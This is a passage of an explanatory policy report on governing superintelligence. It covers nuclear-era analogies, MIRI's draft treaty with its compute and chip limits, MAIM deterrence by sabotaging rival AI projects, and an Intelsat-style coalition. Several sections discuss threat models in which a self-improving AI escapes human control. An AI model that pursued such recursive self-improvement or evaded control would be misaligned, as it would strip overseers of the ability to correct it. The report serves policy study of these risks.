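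Sharing nuclear technology also carried risks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, but the case shows how technology given as a reward for restraint can help a country build nuclear weapons.

### Lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the events of 1946. The United States, then the only nuclear power, formally offered to give up its bombs. The shock of Hiroshima and the recent war made possible an offer that would have sounded naive a few years earlier. But it needed the support of officials who cared mainly about American power, and they abandoned it as soon as it seemed to require serious sacrifices. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office, because Secretary of War Henry Stimson appealed for international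 control just before he retired. They also warn that violent solutions can gain support. During the American monopoly, several generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that rivals will reject a plan as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing already makes a similar complaint about American calls to slow AI down. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that an agreement should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty.

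Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted, partial measures may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The survival of the IAEA supports this. However, the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. An AI agreement as successful as the NPT could therefore still fail at its main task. This helps explain why a 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence includes controls closer in ambition to those proposed in 1946.

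### How far the comparison holds

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, helps them identify arrangements that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since a comparison with almost any dangerous technology could provide warnings. Hatz's review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so it may underrepresent people who reject the comparison. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) is more sceptical, noting that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials that are unevenly spread around the world.

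Nuclear activity is easier to detect than AI development. Uranium is radioactive, and seismometers on other continents can pick up a test explosion, but chips give off no such signal. A trained model is also a file, so a thief needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, however, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if governments concentrate on chips and develop the verification methods early. This would help more with the training of new models than with copies of models that have already leaked.

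AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear energy had in 1946, when no company was selling nuclear electricity. An international authority over nuclear energy would have displaced hardly any existing business, while one that took over advanced AI would affect firms in almost every industry. Dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate from ordinary ones, because a model that finds flaws in software can help either the software's owner or an attacker.

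In 2024 O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a bargain of benefits for restraint modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The appeal of joining depends on what a country can get without doing so. Anyone can already download a model only a few months behind the best closed ones, so access to models is a weak reward. Access to chips would be a stronger one because chips are scarce physical goods.

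Governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while companies build most advanced AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that international organisations often resist the direct participation of private firms. But private ownership is a less serious difference than it first appears, because an AI agency could inspect companies through agreements with their governments, as the IAEA already does with privately owned power stations. The agency would still depend on governments being willing to impose the rules on companies important to their economies.

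A more basic problem with the comparison to AI is that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a country competing with others. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have more interests in common than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946.

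The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect after almost 25. AI has changed enormously in the past four years. A treaty that defined dangerous AI by today's methods could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. Baruch anticipated a milder version of this problem. In his speech, published on Atomic Archive, he proposed that the authority constantly re-examine the line between dangerous and harmless activities and move it as new discoveries were made.

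## A treaty to halt development: the MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a complete draft treaty to stop AI from becoming more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, with notes on the arms-control treaties they borrow from. Countries could keep using the AI they already have, but would not train stronger general-purpose systems until people knew how to make superintelligence safe. The researchers think this could take decades.

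The case for the treaty holds even if the estimate of the danger is modest. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and Scher and his co-authors argue that governments refuse to accept far smaller risks from nuclear power. MIRI is more pessimistic. Its May 2026 *Summary* of the draft says that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. A halt by one country would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and a halt by only those two countries might gain a couple of years.

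### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The treaty therefore limits the amount of computation, counted in FLOP:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
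| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would ban training new models with that much compute but let people keep running the existing ones. Its separate limit on further training would stop people from greatly improving them.

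Scher and his co-authors set the ban below the existing frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and required them to scrap dozens of warships. Officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

### Limits on chips and research

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored data centre. The choice of 16 depends on how quickly a cluster can reach the training limits:

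| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Someone running 16 unregistered H100s would need a week to reach the level of computation that requires approval and two years to reach the level that is banned. A lower limit on unregistered chips would catch more people and be harder to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. The draft's fifth article gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix has registration running into the second year. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a monitored site and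 use them remotely.

The treaty would also restrict four kinds of research: improving how general-purpose AI is trained, spreading training over many small sites, designing better AI chips, and improving how those chips are made. Officials would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would be illegal. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. Scher and his co-authors think governments could enforce this because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical.

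### One training run under the rules

Suppose Canada has joined, and a Canadian company wants to train a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take just under six days. The cluster has more than 16 chips, so it must already be on the register. Because the run exceeds 10²² FLOP, the company has to report it beforehand and let officials examine all its code and training data. Inspectors from the United States and China then come to the data centre, and training can't start until both have approved it in writing. They will refuse if the code uses a technique that isn't on an official list. During training, officials can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if its abilities worry them. They can also test the finished model.

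A larger run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal however cooperative the company was. The draft's wording would also forbid a second round of training with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the total would still be below 10²⁴. The company could try to hide the original run by using 16 unregistered chips, but the run would then take a year and would still be illegal without approval. However, officials could make an exception if the model only read X-rays.

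### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, review training runs and classify research from day to day. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately for up to 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require the council's agreement. This partly solves the problem of a treaty going out of date before countries ratify it. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Two rivals would therefore write the rules for everyone else, which Scher and his co-authors defend as a reflection of who leads in AI.

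The council would decide by consensus, which revives the veto that Baruch fought over in 1946. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. But each would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. If China refused an inspection, the United States could draw its own conclusions and act on them, much as Acheson and Lippmann expected great powers to do under a nuclear treaty.

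Countries that stayed out of the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly, stop once the danger had passed, and take no territory. Members would promise not to retaliate for such attacks, but a country that never signed might treat an air strike as the start of a war.

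A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its chipmaking machines. It would remain a possible target afterwards. These terms are much stricter than those of the NPT.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and his co-authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt.

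### The path to a treaty

Scher and his co-authors don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would also start tracking chips at home. In the second, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving alignment and preparing society, and the last is for building superintelligence safely.

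The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came, because a government that knows where its chips are can regulate them for other reasons. But a gradual path fits badly with MIRI's warning against waiting, because models improve and chips spread during the years spent building confidence.

### Objections and replies

Better algorithms could make any limit measured in FLOP obsolete. The computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. Scher and his co-authors think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible, so they want to restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry even more about sudden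 advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

Restricting research would work best against ideas that need large experiments, because those experiments require registered chips. A few people with ordinary computers could still look for an entirely different way to build AI, and Scher and his co-authors concede that governments might not notice.

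A government could also sign the treaty and cheat. MIRI replies that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, and that a secret project would employ many people, any of whom could report it and receive asylum abroad. On-site inspectors, sensors and cameras would monitor the registered chips. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. Scher and his co-authors estimate that smugglers have already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China. If only 10,000 of these stayed hidden, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit, in about 12 days.

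Open cheating could be even faster. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in under three hours, though training a superintelligence might take far longer. Destroying the world's chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but Scher and his co-authors decided against this because it would also end the use of existing AI. They rely instead on quick detection and governments' willingness to act, which is a serious weakness because the chips and factories needed to break the treaty would remain in place.

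MIRI answers the objection about non-members in a separate post, arguing that a coalition controlling chips can succeed without every country. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, nobody outside could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and members would check that nobody was renting their data centres for banned work. Citizens of member countries couldn't legally help a foreign project, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services.

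This argument is strong on hardware, because few firms make the machines, memory and logic chips, but weaker on people and ideas. MIRI acknowledges that a few researchers who moved abroad could speed up an outside project considerably, and that algorithms developed there could slowly reduce the coalition's advantage. The post cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but sanctions didn't stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. By MIRI's own reasoning, even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable. The argument also depends on both the United States and China taking part.

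During a halt lasting decades, people could die whom more capable AI would have saved. Scher and his co-authors accept that the treaty gives up benefits, though it would leave existing models and specialised medical AI available. They say that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but still be too short, and that leaders could end a long halt early. Some companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. But early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

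Whether the delay would save lives overall depends on numbers that nobody knows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year delay would lead to 120 million preventable deaths. A 10 percent risk of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of 800 million lives, so the halt would be worth it. But if superintelligence could prevent two-thirds of all deaths, the delay would also lead to 800 million preventable deaths. This comparison favors the treaty by assuming that it removes the whole risk. It also leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution.

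The growth in AI capabilities since the draft appeared is a harder objection to answer. The treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and his co-authors warned that once a model could do that, or cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive checks. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. In April 2026 the company withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

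Algorithms have also improved. If their efficiency triples each year, training with 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves about what 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP did when the draft appeared, which is roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3. Officials could lower the limits, but that wouldn't affect models that companies have already trained. The July 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still describes the plan as technically sufficient if implemented today, while warning that advances in AI could weaken it. Without stricter rules on running models, that claim is now doubtful.

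### Public support

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published on October 22, 2025. It would prohibit development until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. MIRI's conditions for ending a halt don't include public support. The statement doesn't specify how a ban would work.

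More than 700 people had signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures. The early signatories listed in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The group is unusually broad, but according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), AI companies ignored the same institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training.

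ControlAI lobbies legislators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty enforced through export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing. Miotti reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, which for some could include a ban.

Most Americans favour slower AI development. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported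 a similar figure, 63 percent, in February. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters in a December 2025 survey preferred careful development to a rapid effort to stay ahead of countries like China.

People who want to slow AI development do not necessarily support MIRI's treaty. A September 2026 survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The treaty would let people keep today's AI, so some of those who reject a complete stop might accept it, though none of these results shows how many.

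### Governments and Congress

The treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither government wants to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, although he added that "we have to watch it". China has also rejected a slowdown, according to Sacks.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas MIRI's treaty is meant to end. The bill would also pause training runs of at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Under the bill, violators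 could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The reach of the ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The Standard describes the House version as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. Under the summary's broader wording, companies would have to stop a stage earlier, and some could already be close to breaking the law.

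Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day.

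Party leaders haven't committed to that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against even a special House panel on AI, because it would take work away from their own committees. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where overriding a veto and approving a treaty each take a two-thirds vote.

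## Deterrence instead of agreement: threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Countries might also restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state dares to seek sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

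This is partly a forecast, since they expect powerful states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They say they aren't calling for attacks, and their advice is about keeping the standoff from turning into a war.

### The argument

A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than other states could counter them, perhaps including a way to neutralise nuclear arsenals. The most likely route to such control is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement that could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Other states couldn't rely on a promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the owner lost control of the system. They therefore have a motive to stop the project whether or not they expect the owner to keep control.

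*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states also have the means to sabotage a rival's project. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply is fragile. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a project to open attacks on its equipment. States would start with milder actions, which would give the target a chance to stop.

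Two other policies accompany the threat. Terrorists are hard to deter, so governments should keep advanced chips and trained models away from them by tracking chips, licensing exports and guarding against theft. The United States should also stay competitive, for instance by making AI chips at home in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan.

Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer this combination to a voluntary halt, which they think nobody could enforce, and to an American crash project, which would provoke the sabotage they describe.

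### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, countries would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that critics therefore shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. In their view, a country doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter rivals even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

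In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that this change removes what kept the peace during the Cold War, when each superpower was fairly safe because a first strike would have been suicidal. Under MAIM, each has to be ready to strike first all the time. Mazarr works at RAND, an American research institute that has published much of the criticism of MAIM.

The two kinds of deterrence also call for opposite preparations. Hiding missiles in submarines made nuclear war less likely, because neither side had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Protecting data centres equally well would rule out the quieter forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this would leave only missile attacks, making deterrence dangerously unstable.

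Leaving AI projects open to sabotage conflicts with protecting their models from theft. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that supporters of MAIM might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The companies' defences would have to keep out a criminal gang but let in a Chinese intelligence agency, and it isn't clear that anyone can build such defences.

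### Whether rivals would be frightened enough

MAIM works only if governments believe that falling behind would be disastrous. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either China or the United States could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, which most frontier companies are planning for, could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

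Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. New drugs would still need trials and new weapons factories, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominating other countries. Delaney points out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even a clever attack on an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

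Deterrence depends on what governments believe, and in early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either side expected a sudden defeat. Chinese experts mostly regarded the competition as gradual and cared as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. Victor Gao's remark about AI dominance suggests more alarm, but he doesn't speak for the government. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies don't need to be very alarmed to act, because spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already their job. That explains why the agencies would prepare for sabotage, but not why a president would approve an attack.

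### Seeing how close a project is

A government also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable measures of progress. A better algorithm may be invisible from outside. When DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is good evidence that governments can miss an advance, but weaker evidence that they would miss a superintelligence, because R1 only narrowed the American lead.

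It would be dangerous to either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If American analysts missed a new kind of model, they might learn of it only once China was dominant. Each side would also know that the other might attack on a false alarm, which would give both a reason to attack first. Close monitoring could make things worse, because a spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal its methods too.

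Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They add that poor visibility is dangerous in any race, with or without MAIM. But a country with no plan to attack can tolerate some uncertainty about its rival, whereas a wrong estimate can start a war if the country has promised to attack at a certain point. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to this depends on the forecast that frightened states would make such plans anyway.

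Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states demand them under threat of sabotage. David Abecassis, a researcher speaking for himself, calls this circular in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it needs inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but other governments have good reason to resist blackmail.

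### Where to draw the line

A red line is a limit whose crossing would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code, but a foreign government can't tell from that how close the company is to full automation.

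Moving the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a better programming model for ordinary customers also gets a model that is better at AI research. Its engineers can extend the model's abilities after training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly says that Russian pilots are probably more cautious around NATO countries because they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. But a blackout or an intruding jet is visible, while research becomes automated gradually and out of public view.

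If talks failed to settle the limit, Hendrycks and Khoja expect small early acts of sabotage to communicate it. But a warning works only if the target knows who sent it, which fits poorly with their claim that sabotage can deter without a known culprit.

### What sabotage would achieve

Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He admits these games are a small sample. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear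 weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated enough to disrupt fairly easily, and that protecting it would delay the leader.

Successful sabotage might still be a poor deterrent. The RAND researchers point out that a country which abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, giving up is worth 0, and a failed attempt wastes 5. If p is the chance that the project survives, trying pays when

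100p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 4.8 percent.

If a failed attempt meant a loss of 100 instead of 5, the project would need a better than even chance of success to be worth attempting. Rivals would therefore have to threaten much more than the project itself to deter a determined country. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and considers such threats far more likely to escalate out of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the scheme would be useful even against a country that raced regardless. That country would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. These benefits are real but much smaller than the original promise that no state would dare to race. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that, in practice, a state expecting an attack would not be willing to race whatever the consequences.

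### The risk of war

The RAND critics fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might skip sabotage and choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

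Delaney estimates how likely the main steps are, with China as the saboteur:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development as its supporters expect. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to act if it expected a fight. But anyone who wants to encourage MAIM has to accept some risk of that second outcome.

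RAND's researchers would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and protect their data centres and essential services. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over racing or restricting progress. Resilience makes sense if AI's dangers arrive gradually, as Mazarr expects, but it is less reassuring if one project could suddenly produce a system nobody can control, because it would not stop that project.

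### From threats back to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to cooperation. A wary government won't accept a halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it, and the spying and sabotage behind MAIM would let it do both, if crudely. Rivals could then replace some of the spying with chips that report their location and with AI-assisted inspections of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests joint off-switches, and expresses the hope that countries could eventually develop more advanced AI under supervision and share the benefits.

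Better information would allow an earlier red line, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. Abecassis wants to put that line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to see than automated research. This would also hold back useful AI. With such a red line, MAIM would closely resemble the MIRI treaty, which also allows attacks on data centres as a last resort. The treaty's advantage is that its members would know the limits beforehand and would have agreed to them.

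Delaney thinks verification would determine whether a standoff could last for years. Without it, each side would be tempted to build superintelligence secretly before the other did. He therefore recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. Such research would also be useful for a treaty.

### Wang's warning in November 2026

Wang joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer. His essay of November 22, 2026, is titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*. He wrote it after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than that proof, so AI may soon automate it. He finds it hard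 to imagine people keeping control if such systems improve themselves without limits.

The 2025 strategy had already singled out fully automated AI research as an activity to deter. In the essay, Wang asks his own industry to leave what he calls the default path, and criticises the "lazy" belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers need only make it safe. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. Press accounts of the essay don't mention sabotage or deterrence, so the essay isn't evidence that he has abandoned MAIM.

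The next day Wang added that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had urged all AI companies to use the vast majority of their compute for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. A limit on research compute would be an easier red line to define than full automation, but a rival would still need some way to check what the chips were being used for.

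## Who should own the project: a coalition of states or shareholders everywhere

A country that owns part of a foreign AI project has less reason to sabotage it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, suggests that a coalition of democracies build AGI, with shares and votes for each member. Nick Bostrom would leave the work to private companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

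### Intelsat's shares and votes

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, recounts its history. In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory and more influence in developing countries. His officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the company COMSAT to set up a global system with foreign partners. Half its shares went to telecommunications firms and half to the public. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, with COMSAT as its manager.

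Members put in capital and paid for the service. In return they got satellite links, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Votes depended on use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. The agreements capped the combined share of later members at 17 percent and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent.

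Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent. The European members, if united, could therefore delay a satellite contract for 60 days, after which the United States could approve it with the votes of those three countries. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

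Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms, and new agreements in 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

This history shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a strategic technology it could build alone, even when no ally forces it to. But a satellite network needs ground stations abroad, so the Americans had to get some foreign consent. Intelsat also faced weak competition, since the rival system that the Soviet Union set up in 1971, Intersputnik, stayed small. The best Chinese AI model is only about three months behind the American ones, so an AI coalition could hardly expect the near-monopoly that Intelsat had for more than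 a decade.

### A coalition to build AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes almost all leading-edge logic chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China, other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in later, as could Taiwan, under the name "Chinese Taipei".

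| Owner | Part of the project | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Pays for its shares and votes |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Pay for their shares and vote |
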